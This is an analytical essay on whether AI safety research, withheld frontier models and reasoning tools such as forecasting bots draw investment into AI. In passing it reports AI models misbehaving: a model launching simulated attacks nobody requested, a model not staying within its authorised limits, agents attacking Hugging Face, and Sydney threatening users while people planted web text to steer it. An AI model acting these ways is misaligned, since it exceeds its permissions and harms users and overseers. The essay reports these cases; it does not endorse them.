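Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thinks the episode was mostly theatre. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalled the panic in April, the hushed meetings in Washington and the jump in Anthropic's valuation. He pointed out that two months later the company added some safeguards and sold a similar model to anyone who could pay. His account leaves out that Anthropic still limited its strongest version, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. Nine weeks was also enough time for some defenders to fix some flaws. The absence of a disaster could mean either that the danger was small or that the precaution worked.

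The rise in Anthropic's valuation had other causes too. Fortune put the company's value at $183 billion in late 2025, and Nolan put it at $380 billion three days after the announcement. Its annualized revenue had reached $30 billion, after rising 58 per cent in March. Investors would have paid more for a company growing that fast whether or not it withheld Mythos, so the valuation is not good evidence that withholding the model attracted them.

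### Scores and proofs without a product

Other releases in 2026 also restricted public use of a model's abilities without keeping those abilities secret. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, but gave only a small group of testers its full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The Next Web reported that month on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an early version of Astra, with its safeguards off, carried out simulated attacks that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The results were a warning about the model and also evidence of how capable it was.

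OpenAI's decision to shelve its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, probably demonstrated less. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. News of this failing is unlikely to impress customers, but a competitor could still infer that OpenAI had a successor nearly ready within weeks of releasing Astra.

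In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Other mathematicians can use the theorems, but rival laboratories learn only that such a model is possible and almost nothing about how to build it. The Lean proofs are also better evidence than test scores, because people who distrust OpenAI can check them without access to the model. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

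Mythos was harder for outsiders to judge in April. Scientific American reported that cybersecurity experts agreed its abilities mattered, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims. Withholding a model can therefore weaken the demonstration for sceptics, who have to take the company's word for it, but it can also strengthen the demonstration for everyone else. When the public can use a model, thousands of people find its mistakes within days, whereas an unreleased model's reputation rests mainly on successes that its maker chose to publish. Without ordinary users to correct them, some investors may come to overestimate what AI can do.

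To avoid the effect, a company would have to keep the result secret as well as the product, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. This is harder for a closely watched company. Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos in March 2026 after a data leak, before Anthropic was ready to announce it. Secrecy can also be dangerous, because governments can't oversee models they don't know about. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Toner argued in an op-ed, summarised by CSET, that oversight must cover the advanced systems companies use internally as well as those they are about to release.

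A company could instead brief only governments, in private, which would avoid exciting customers and most investors. But the officials who need to know about a dangerous model often work for the same governments that fund AI, and a confidential briefing could persuade them to spend more as easily as a public announcement could.

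## Has safety-motivated work drawn investment into AI before?

Safety researchers find it harder to withhold results than companies with products do, because a method for making AI behave better does little good if only its inventors use it. Such methods also make models easier to sell. The best-known example is RLHF, which OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop and which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

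### How a safety method reached ChatGPT

In RLHF, people look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict what people will choose:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is used because human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every answer the language model writes during training. The main alternative is supervised training, in which the language model learns to imitate good answers written by people.

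Paul Christiano started writing about this approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected the simple version to have problems as systems became more capable, because people would struggle to judge the consequences of the systems' actions. But he thought researchers would learn little about those problems, or how to fix them, until someone had built a working version.

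Paul Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted on 25 January 2023, that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on human feedback because it was so expensive. At OpenAI he considered starting with simulated feedback, which would have been enough to show that the method needed only a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. The first RLHF project was therefore meant to persuade other researchers as well as to make a technical contribution.

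Geoffrey Irving led a team that applied RLHF to language models and finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left, Paul Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. A separate team under Ryan Lowe then deployed it.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT succeed?

Oliver Habryka disagreed with Christiano about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI, but he also attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He pointed out that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other lab focused on building more capable AI that had set up its own RLHF system. For two years he had been telling safety researchers that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembered it, Christiano and others had replied that if this were true, commercial researchers would already be working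 on it.

Christiano answered that the model behind ChatGPT was much more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020 even without RLHF. He saw a real but modest difference between two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. He thought OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on examples of good conversations and had very nearly the same effect on the public.

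He was right that RLHF was not the only difference, but that does not settle whether ChatGPT needed it. Habryka argued that good training conversations would have been much more painful to produce without RLHF, and that supervised training would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, while Christiano thought it was that the underlying models were far weaker.

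Another commenter suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones. That would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, because one offensive answer can hurt its reputation more than many slightly duller ones. Google had kept LaMDA from the public partly because it gave toxic answers. This is a better argument for Habryka's side than his original one, because RLHF could then have been decisive even if the two OpenAI models scored almost the same on ordinary tests.

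In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that seemed to test the argument. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF had produced a chatbot that was "economically unviable". He added that users of the message board 4chan had been playing with ChatGPT for months with much less disastrous results.

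But Sydney was a poor test even if Branwen's guess was right. It could read web pages, and users were planting text online to steer it, which ChatGPT's early users could not do. Branwen raised this himself, although he agreed that scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a model will cope with people trying to break it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, whereas text-davinci-002 and an early version of LaMDA did not, and neither had used RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, so the underlying model was different too.

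Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with supervised training alone, it would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT. Microsoft first tried a simpler fix than supervised training or RLHF. It limited the length of conversations, because the worst behaviour tended to come late in long ones. Christiano had said that without RLHF, companies would use "hacky techniques" to fix obvious problems. The limit was one such technique, though it also made the product worse.

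Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, was also famous. It was badly trained, arguing with users and declaring its feelings, but people who read its conversations could see how fluent it was. If investors respond mainly to what a model can do, a chatbot without RLHF might have excited them almost as much as ChatGPT did. It would have been harder to sell, and a company more cautious than Microsoft might never have released it. RLHF may therefore have mattered most when OpenAI's managers were deciding whether their model was fit to release.

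### Would someone else have done it?

Habryka also accused the other side of inconsistency. Some safety researchers had justified working on RLHF by saying it might not happen otherwise, so he argued that they could not excuse its commercial effects by saying someone else would have done the same work.

Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it early let safety researchers start on the next problem sooner. He thought the early work had little commercial effect, because OpenAI's safety team did it before it mattered to anyone's business, and others would have done it once it did. He was especially confident that John Schulman would have, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Habryka did not find this example convincing,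 because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was helping to commercialise AI. As evidence, Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced.

Nobody can find a clean example of that kind after the fact, because almost every later team learned from OpenAI in some way, through its published RLHF work or through researchers who moved to other laboratories. The reply about timing is sound, but its strength depends on how quickly a company could have developed RLHF from nothing once it wanted to sell a chatbot. If that would have taken a few months, the early start hardly mattered. OpenAI's researchers took about two years from their first project in 2017 to get a working version for language models, and Christiano's original schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic.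 A company in a hurry, with better models to start from, would probably have been faster.

Christiano made what he called a wild guess about the influence of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought it had put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which he estimated at 8 to 16 weeks, so RLHF's share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks.

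Habryka was dividing up the credit for ChatGPT, while Christiano was estimating how much later powerful AI would have arrived without him, assuming that others would have done much of his work. Christiano's question is the right one for deciding whether a safety researcher should take on a project. His estimate could still be too low, because it relies on his belief that supervised training would have done nearly as well.

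He also conceded that most of the safety work meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and started to work only with later models. He had expected techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that suited smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work. This argument weakens the case that starting early was useful, but it does not show that starting early was harmful.

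Anthropic said in March 2023 that RLHF "also generates economic value" but was still safety research, and that several of the company's later projects would have been impossible without RLHF. One was Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge answers against written principles and needs less human feedback. Anthropic also hoped that showing how alignment research makes models more valuable would encourage developers to spend more on that research.

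That last hope is that a demonstration effect will increase spending on safety. But a developer who sees that a safety method makes its chatbot more valuable may spend more on the chatbot instead. Anthropic was about to start selling models trained partly in this way, so it had a commercial interest in the answer. Its view is compatible with Habryka's, because a method can be real safety research and still attract money to AI.

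### Safety researchers and GPT-3

Christiano thought the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped train large language models, and that RLHF mattered less. Several of Anthropic's founders worked out the scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019, and partly because of those results they led the effort to train GPT-3. Cottier estimated GPT-3's effect on DeepMind and Google at six months, much more than the few days Christiano attributed to himself.

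GPT-3 is a weaker precedent for safety work than it looks, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build it. It is hard to know how much safety motivated the founders at the time, since their 2023 account was a justification for the company they had set up. They argued that the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would also have to come from large models.

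Christiano's trouble with debate supports them on the second point. It also supports their critics, who could say that safety researchers should have let others build the large models and studied them afterwards. Whether that would have worked depends on whether the developers would have given safety researchers access. In 2020 a researcher outside OpenAI could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, and could not examine its parameters or retrain it from scratch.

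### Warnings that drew builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and has warned for about twenty years that building it could kill everyone. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested Altman and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) quoted the post and interpreted it as an attack made during a quarrel.

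Altman had reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's influence, because Yudkowsky was among the fiercest critics of companies like OpenAI, and a critic who helped start the AI race is easier to dismiss. Altman's post is good evidence about OpenAI, which he co-founded, but he had no part in DeepMind's early funding.

Other evidence supports the DeepMind claim, at least in outline. *DoomsdAI*, a *New York Times* profile carried by DT Next, reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and that Thiel became the company's first major backer. Thiel was already a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, which ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, spoke there that year about using neuroscience to build AGI, according to the reading list for DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*.

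According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), Hassabis won Thiel over at a party at Thiel's house by talking about chess, particularly the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same number of points. According to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026), Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, who argued for it when most people considered AI a dead end.

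These accounts are consistent. Yudkowsky provided the introduction, Hassabis made the pitch, and Nosek argued for the investment inside the firm. An introduction can be decisive for an unknown young company, but Hassabis was already looking for money in the right place and might have reached Thiel some other way. Jaan Tallinn, another donor worried about AI, has played down his own part, saying that his fund joined only DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

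This was not a demonstration effect, because DeepMind was a new company with no famous system to show and Yudkowsky had published arguments, not a program. But those arguments could raise V (the value of building AGI) and L (the loss if an unfriendly rival built it first) in the budget example. A warning that AI might become powerful enough to end the world can therefore persuade some people to fund AI development.

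Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* includes a *New York Times* summary saying that the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it". Karnofsky feared that hype would lead people to the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led, had itself directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, hoping to influence a laboratory that it expected to be important. Microsoft invested 33 times as much two years later, so the grant mattered more to OpenAI as a small, new non-profit than to the later boom.

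Yudkowsky wanted most of the AI field shut down, but his writing also drew people into it. He wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction, to teach the habits of clear thinking that he valued. The reporter who profiled him routinely met employees of leading AI companies who admitted that it had inspired their choice of career. Some of them presumably went to work on safety, and others might have ended up in AI without it.

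Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI can't be justified, because the field includes the people who invented the methods. But Yudkowsky probably helped DeepMind get its first large investment somewhat earlier or more easily than it otherwise would have. DeepMind went on to build AlphaGo, so a little of the money South Korea pledged to AI after AlphaGo's 2016 victory may trace back indirectly to a conference run by people worried about the dangers of AI.

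### Elicit and the forecasting bots

Reasoning tools resemble GPT-3 and ChatGPT more closely than Yudkowsky's warnings do, because people can see them work. Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and pulls their findings into tables, began at Ought, a non-profit that studied how to use machine learning to support careful thinking. Ought's researchers were interested in breaking hard questions into small pieces that people could check, an idea close to Christiano's plans for what should come after RLHF. Early versions of Elicit used other companies' language models, including GPT-3, so its main contribution was showing what such models could do for a researcher with a good interface.

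Elicit became a separate company in 2023 with about $9 million from investors, and raised another $22 million in early 2025. Even if all $31 million was new to AI and permanently raised yearly spending by that amount, which it could not do, the increase would be about 0.016 per cent of $200 billion, the low end of Habryka's range for total yearly AI investment. With spending growing 50 per cent a year, that would bring progress forward by less than five hours.

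The direct effect of the money was therefore negligible. Elicit could have had a larger indirect effect by convincing someone at a large company that language models were useful for research, but there is no public sign that it did. The order of events suggests that ChatGPT helped Elicit attract investment instead. Investors funded Elicit ten months after ChatGPT came out, when they were looking for almost any company that could put language models to use.

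Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024) argued that advocates of reasoning tools should try to get frontier laboratories and governments "impressed" by the tools as soon as possible, so that they would start to invest in them. Its examples of work already under way included two papers on forecasting with language models, a company called FutureSearch, and a series of contests for bots on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events.

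A month later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and claimed that it was better than human forecasters. The bot searched the news, wrote out arguments on each side and gave a probability. On 177 past questions from Metaculus, it was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.0 per cent for the combined forecast of the site's users, a difference of about one question.

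Critics soon objected that the test was unfair because the events had already happened, so the bot's searches could turn up articles that gave away the answers. Danny Halawi, lead researcher on one of the forecasting papers that Forethought had listed, had built a rival system, but he used the centre's own code to run the bot on 324 other questions and compared its Brier score with the crowd's. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.141 and the bot 0.195, so the bot improved on constant answers of 50 per cent by only about half as much as the crowd did.

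Even so, bots kept improving. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest that hundreds of people enter, and an AI has since won it. A single contest has only a few dozen questions, so luck can affect the results a lot, and most of the human entrants are amateurs. In Metaculus's separate contests for bots, a team of professional forecasters still beat the best bots in the spring of 2025. But a win in the Cup is much better evidence than the 2024 claim, because the bots had to forecast events that had not happened yet, so they could not look up the answers.

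Nobody seems to have traced a laboratory project, a government programme or a large investment to any of these results. Start-ups that sell forecasts have raised money, but their investors were backing a product and came after the general boom. The bots may have influenced someone privately, as the Gmail feature influenced Kevin Scott at Microsoft, without any email about it coming out in court. By 2024, however, the people with the largest AI budgets were already using better language models than the ones inside the bots. They had little to learn from a bot about what the underlying model could do, though they had more to learn about whether anyone would pay for good forecasts.

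## Could a reasoning tool that adds nothing technically new have this effect?

Reasoning tools are AI tools meant to help people find out what is true or decide well, and most of them run on somebody else's language model. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecaster as usually a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, plus a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, search tools and advice on when to hand part of the work to other copies of itself. Alexander asked a forecaster built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7 per cent and listed 212 sources, taking five minutes and costing $8. A tool from its rival Preseen gave 8.8 per cent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

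An engineer at a frontier laboratory would learn almost nothing about building better models from this. The worry is that such a tool could speed up AI anyway, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. The tool shows a capability that decision-makers had doubted.
2. They respond by spending money.
3. The money speeds up AI in general, and not only tools of the same kind.
4. Nothing else would soon have had the same effect.

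The worry is reasonable, because OpenAI was already offering developers most of ChatGPT's abilities before it released ChatGPT. But the argument fails if any of its premises is false. Someone who gave each premise an even chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 6 per cent chance of being right. The premises are probably not independent, because a tool that astonishes a finance minister is also more likely to get him to spend money, so the true figure should be somewhat higher.

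### Would it surprise the people with money?

In a 2024 Forethought essay, Lukas Finnveden hoped that reasoning tools would impress laboratories and governments, but he was unsure they would. He wondered whether any demonstration in a single field could convince such people, or whether they judge by their general sense of how clever a model is, its scores on other tests and how fast AI is changing the world. He also saw a discouraging precedent in the fact that careful forecasting by humans has never been widely adopted. He thought AI forecasting would be adopted more easily, because a human forecaster with good methods but no experience of a profession cannot easily outcompete the people in it, whereas AI systems should eventually outperform experts by enough to make switching worthwhile.

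By the summer of 2026, AI forecasters had impressed at least one audience. Alexander reported that they got all the attention at that year's prediction-market conference, even though betting on future events had just become a multi-billion-dollar industry. But the people there were enthusiasts, and he noted that those who follow the trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. A minister who had never seen the trend lines might have been more surprised, but might also have paid no attention.

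Forethought later argued in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that the main obstacle to good reasoning tools used to be the quality of the underlying models, but that by 2026 it was increasingly a lack of effort in building them. Forethought is fairly confident that developers could make several such tools very useful with current models, and that nobody has done so yet. If so, there is a gap between what the models can do and what people have seen them do, which makes it more likely that a tool with no new technique would surprise people.

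The same argument weakens the third premise. A funder who learns that good tools need more building effort should hire people to build tools, which does little for the next frontier model. This may not last, because Forethought expects AI systems to do more and more of the development work. Better tools would then require a large computing budget, and money for reasoning tools would start going to computing, as other AI money does.

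### Who pays, and who ends up with the money?

Investors fund reasoning tools. In September 2026, Mantic announced that it had raised $25 million, just after its system beat every human contestant in the summer's Metaculus Cup. Radical Ventures led the round, and the backers included Microsoft's venture fund and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). The contest had ended only that month, and investors rarely agree on a round that quickly, so the win may have affected the announcement more than the decision to invest.

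Other tools attract much less investment. In November the London start-up Sequent raised $2.2 million for Alan, an AI tool that searches for mathematical proofs that a piece of software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). One backer was the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. The difference in funding may be due to the customers. A partner at Radical Ventures said hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for Mantic's forecasts because they could make money from them immediately. A co-founder of Preseen also called hedge funds the quickest buyers, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. His company had used its tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is an effective demonstration for an investor, though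 people who lose money on such bets do not usually tell reporters.

Some of this money reaches the frontier laboratories, because Mantic adapts their models instead of training its own from scratch, but the amounts are small. If customers bought a million forecasts a year at the $8 that Alexander paid, and the model's maker received the whole price, it would get $8 million a year. Anthropic took in about that much every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

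A customer who likes a tool may go on to buy the general model underneath, and this could matter more. The American defence department has a research tool called GAMECHANGER, which searches more than 50,000 policy documents and often shortens months of work to hours. In mid-2026 officials moved it onto GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models such as Google's Gemini, partly so that more staff would find it. More than 1.6 million people had used the platform in its first six months (ExecutiveGov, *CDAO to Move GAMECHANGER Policy Search Tool Onto GenAI.mil*, 2026). On 31 August officials announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Gemini there (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The general models had attracted users before the research tool arrived, so the tool did not create the demand. But an official who came for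 the policy search would now find the frontier laboratories' products next to it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people who care about safety can get useful applications built sooner. It estimates that the gain may be only weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable or fashionable ones, because somebody else is about to build them. The gain could be many months or even years for applications that are hard to imagine or that few people would pay for.

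These estimates apply to demonstrations as well as to benefits, and given them, two of the premises are rarely true together. A tool that investors would rush to copy is likely to appear soon anyway. If a tool would otherwise stay unbuilt for years, usually nobody expects to make money from it, so showing that it works will not start a rush. The worry applies only to a valuable tool whose value hardly anyone has recognised. ChatGPT came close to this, since its success surprised even OpenAI, but such cases are rare and hard to identify beforehand.

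A forecasting tool that adds nothing technically new would no longer have this effect. By the autumn of 2026, at least three companies were selling AI forecasts, one of them to the British government, and Forethought believed there was probably already an appetite for investing in forecasting. Investors would learn little from another company with a slightly better scaffold.

### Hype in one direction, talent in the other

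Forethought argues in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) that some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, are peripheral to the main line of AI progress and can affect timelines in only two ways. They can add to the general hype and so to investment, which shortens timelines, and they can draw talented people away from other areas of AI, which lengthens them. Forethought thinks the net effect is likely to be very small, so for a well-chosen tool the benefits of having it sooner should matter much more.

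The effect on talent could easily be larger than the effect on investment. If about 10,000 people in the world do the work that most determines how fast frontier models improve, and the team building a reasoning tool hires five of them, that removes 0.05 per cent of those people. An extra $50 million is about 0.007 per cent of what the four largest buyers plan to invest in 2026. If people and money matter equally, the five departures slow AI by about seven times as much as the money speeds it up. The 10,000 is only a guess, but the true number would have to be about 70,000 for the two effects to cancel out.

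This depends on where the five people come from. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and he got the idea for the company because he needed help predicting world events relevant to AI. That work was probably not making the next model much better, so his departure may not have slowed it. Builders motivated by safety are likely to hire others with the same motivation, who would not otherwise have been training frontier models. The tools Forethought wants to encourage may therefore have less of the offsetting effect than Forethought suggests.

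Forethought's reassuring answer excluded tools that automate research in one field, because they may help people automate it in others, including AI research itself, and could have more than a trivial effect on timelines. For these tools, it proposed comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with the benefit of having more time to prepare if nobody builds it. It conceded that people disagree so much about the harm of shorter timelines that no single answer would satisfy everyone. A research assistant like Elicit is hard to classify, since a program that finds and summarises medical papers can do the same for machine learning papers.

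### When the effect is the goal

Finnveden's essay treats a demonstration effect as something to aim for. He distinguishes direct strategies, which improve AI's ability to help people reason, from indirect ones, which use demonstrations, tests and arguments to show that such AI is coming so that others will prepare for it. One practical advantage of the indirect strategy is that a builder can easily measure whether a demonstration works. Another is that it does not matter if the method stops working on later models, or if a richer company eventually displaces the builder, because by then the demonstration may already have served to "wake people up".

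He hoped that people, once alerted, would invest in better reasoning tools, demand more openness from AI companies, and develop ways to check the output of those companies' systems. He was only "somewhat" in favour of the indirect strategy, and he advised concentrating on its cheapest parts, such as good forecasting tests and early work with important users. He also wanted people to start such projects inside AI companies, or at least to consult the companies so that their staff would be impressed enough to build something similar if outsiders fell behind.

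Finnveden's hope and Forethought's reassurance are compatible if people impressed by a demonstration respond by moving existing resources. A laboratory that takes fifty engineers off other projects to work on forecasting slows the rest of its research a little. But a tool's builder cannot control what an executive concludes from it. She may decide that the company needs a forecasting team, or that a model that can forecast is worth more than she thought and the company should buy more chips. The worry is about the second response, and a demonstration good enough to produce the first could produce both.

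In *Project ideas* (2024), an earlier list, Lukas Finnveden preferred work that gets more out of the abilities a model already has to work that gives it new ones. He reasoned that a model that turned against its makers could probably use all its abilities, including those nobody had noticed, so it is safer for people to find those abilities and put them to use. A reasoning tool that adds nothing technically new is the kind of work he preferred, and its effect on AI progress comes almost entirely through demonstration.

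Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, faced a similar choice in 2023, when she wanted to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. She expected the measurements to bring powerful AI sooner, partly by demonstrating commercial uses and attracting investment. She thought the benefits outweighed this, because the measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and let companies base their precautions on what their models could do.

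Before going ahead, Ajeya Cotra checked for the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when many people could each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them will take it even if the others are right to hold back. In her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she asked 47 senior people working on AI risk, and 30 answered. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Their first reactions were more divided, and 11 of the 30 said they were torn. She chose the people herself, and the 17 who did not answer may have felt differently, but the majority is large.

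Habryka leaned towards approval despite his worries about ChatGPT's release, but he cared most about what the grants would pay for. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million project to train frontier models on a large variety of games, but probably good to fund smaller adjustments to existing models for under about $1 million. Nate Soares had no idea whether the grants would do good. He feared that measurements would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding when they showed danger. His objection also applies to Finnveden's strategy, because alerting people helps only if they then have something useful to do.

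### An hour for $50 million

A figure of $725 billion, within the range that the four largest buyers gave in October for their 2026 capital spending, would be about 77 per cent more than they spent in 2025. The formula used earlier for ChatGPT, which divides ln(1 + x) by ln(1 + g), turns an extra sum into time saved. For $50 million a year, x is 50 ÷ 725,000, or 0.000069, and so

Δ = 0.000069 ÷ ln(1.77) = 0.000069 ÷ 0.571 ≈ 0.00012 years

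This is about 64 minutes. Bringing progress forward by a week would take about 1.1 per cent more spending, or $8 billion a year. The table also gives the result for some real sums.

| Extra spending each year | Comparable sum | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| $2.2 million | Sequent's funding round | 3 minutes |
| $25 million | Mantic's funding round | 32 minutes |
| $50 million | Two rounds like Mantic's | 1 hour |
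| $3.5 billion | South Korea's planned frontier programme | 3 days |
| $8 billion | | 1 week |

Because the formula is for a lasting rise, each sum would have to arrive every year and grow with everything else. Mantic's investors paid once, so 32 minutes is far too high for that round. Like the ChatGPT figures, these are upper limits. However, not all of the $725 billion is for AI, and if only half of it were, the times would double.

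Newer figures do not change the answer much. At the third quarter's growth rate of 84 per cent, $50 million buys 59 minutes. Fitzgerald thought a combined trillion dollars was likely in 2027, which would be growth of only about 37 per cent, and $50 million would then buy about 83 minutes. In October, Microsoft cut $5 billion from its 2026 plan, a hundred times that amount.

For a builder who accepts these figures, the tool is worth building in the ordinary case if it does more for people's preparation than one extra hour would. Unlikely large reactions matter more. A 1 per cent chance of prompting someone to spend another $8 billion a year takes away 1.7 hours of preparation time on average, more than the certain $50 million does.

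### Why an hour may be too low

The formula gives every dollar the same effect, but a dollar does more in a field with little funding. Suppose a capability attracts $50 million a year worldwide, growing by 25 per cent a year, and a striking tool permanently doubles that funding. By the same formula, the capability would then arrive about three years sooner. This hardly affects general AI if the capability is a sideline, as a better argument checker probably is. If general AI needs the capability and the laboratories have neglected it, general AI could arrive weeks or months sooner. Large language models were arguably in that position before GPT-3.

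By 2026 it was much harder to find a neglected capability of that kind, because so many people were looking. Finnveden advised builders of reasoning tools to avoid anything the industry already had huge incentives to pursue, such as systems that work independently for long periods or that learn from text written by other models. He expected the industry to do it better. A builder who follows this advice also avoids most of the work where extra money would speed up general AI.

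A government's first serious interest in AI matters beyond its initial spending, because ministries tend to renew programmes and neighbouring countries may copy them. South Korea's response to AlphaGo began with about 50 billion won a year in extra funding, and its frontier programme for 2027 is more than ninety times as large, although much else happened in between. But most rich governments have already taken an interest in AI. A reasoning tool would have to draw the attention of a part of government that had not noticed AI, or make AI seem urgent to one that had.

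New competitors would also have a larger effect than their budgets alone, because they can push their rivals to move faster. Mantic's backers are not evidence that forecasting is attracting new competitors, since Microsoft and Thinking Machines Lab were already competing in AI, and Mantic buys from frontier laboratories rather than competing with them.

A fourth reason is the companies' finances. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after their investments in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language report based on the Financial Times. Google's parent planned to sell $85 billion of securities. Companies that depend on outside money must keep investors and lenders convinced, so a demonstration could now have an effect by preventing a cut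 in investment. A popular forecaster might help a little, but an investor in Google is far more likely to look at Google's sales.

### An argument checker and an automated strategist

Reasoning tools differ so much in how they meet the four premises that an average across them is not very useful. For example, a small non-profit might build either of two tools from the same commercial model. One, an argument checker, reads an essay, looks up its factual claims, points out contradictions, and marks passages that would persuade a reader just as well if the conclusion were false. Finnveden's list includes all of these functions. The other, an automated strategist for a defence ministry, reads intelligence reports and proposes plans.

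In terms of the budget example, the two tools differ most in L, the loss from letting a rival succeed alone. For the argument checker, L is close to zero, because a defence ministry has little reason to worry if a rival country's students write better essays. V, the value of success, is modest too, because the people who would benefit most from having their arguments checked are often the least willing to pay for it. For the strategist, L could be defeat in a war, so a demonstration that raised p even slightly could justify a very large budget. Secrecy would also make it hard for a ministry to find out whether its rivals had such a system. Preseen's co-founder has expressed a similar worry about ordinary forecasting, saying he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

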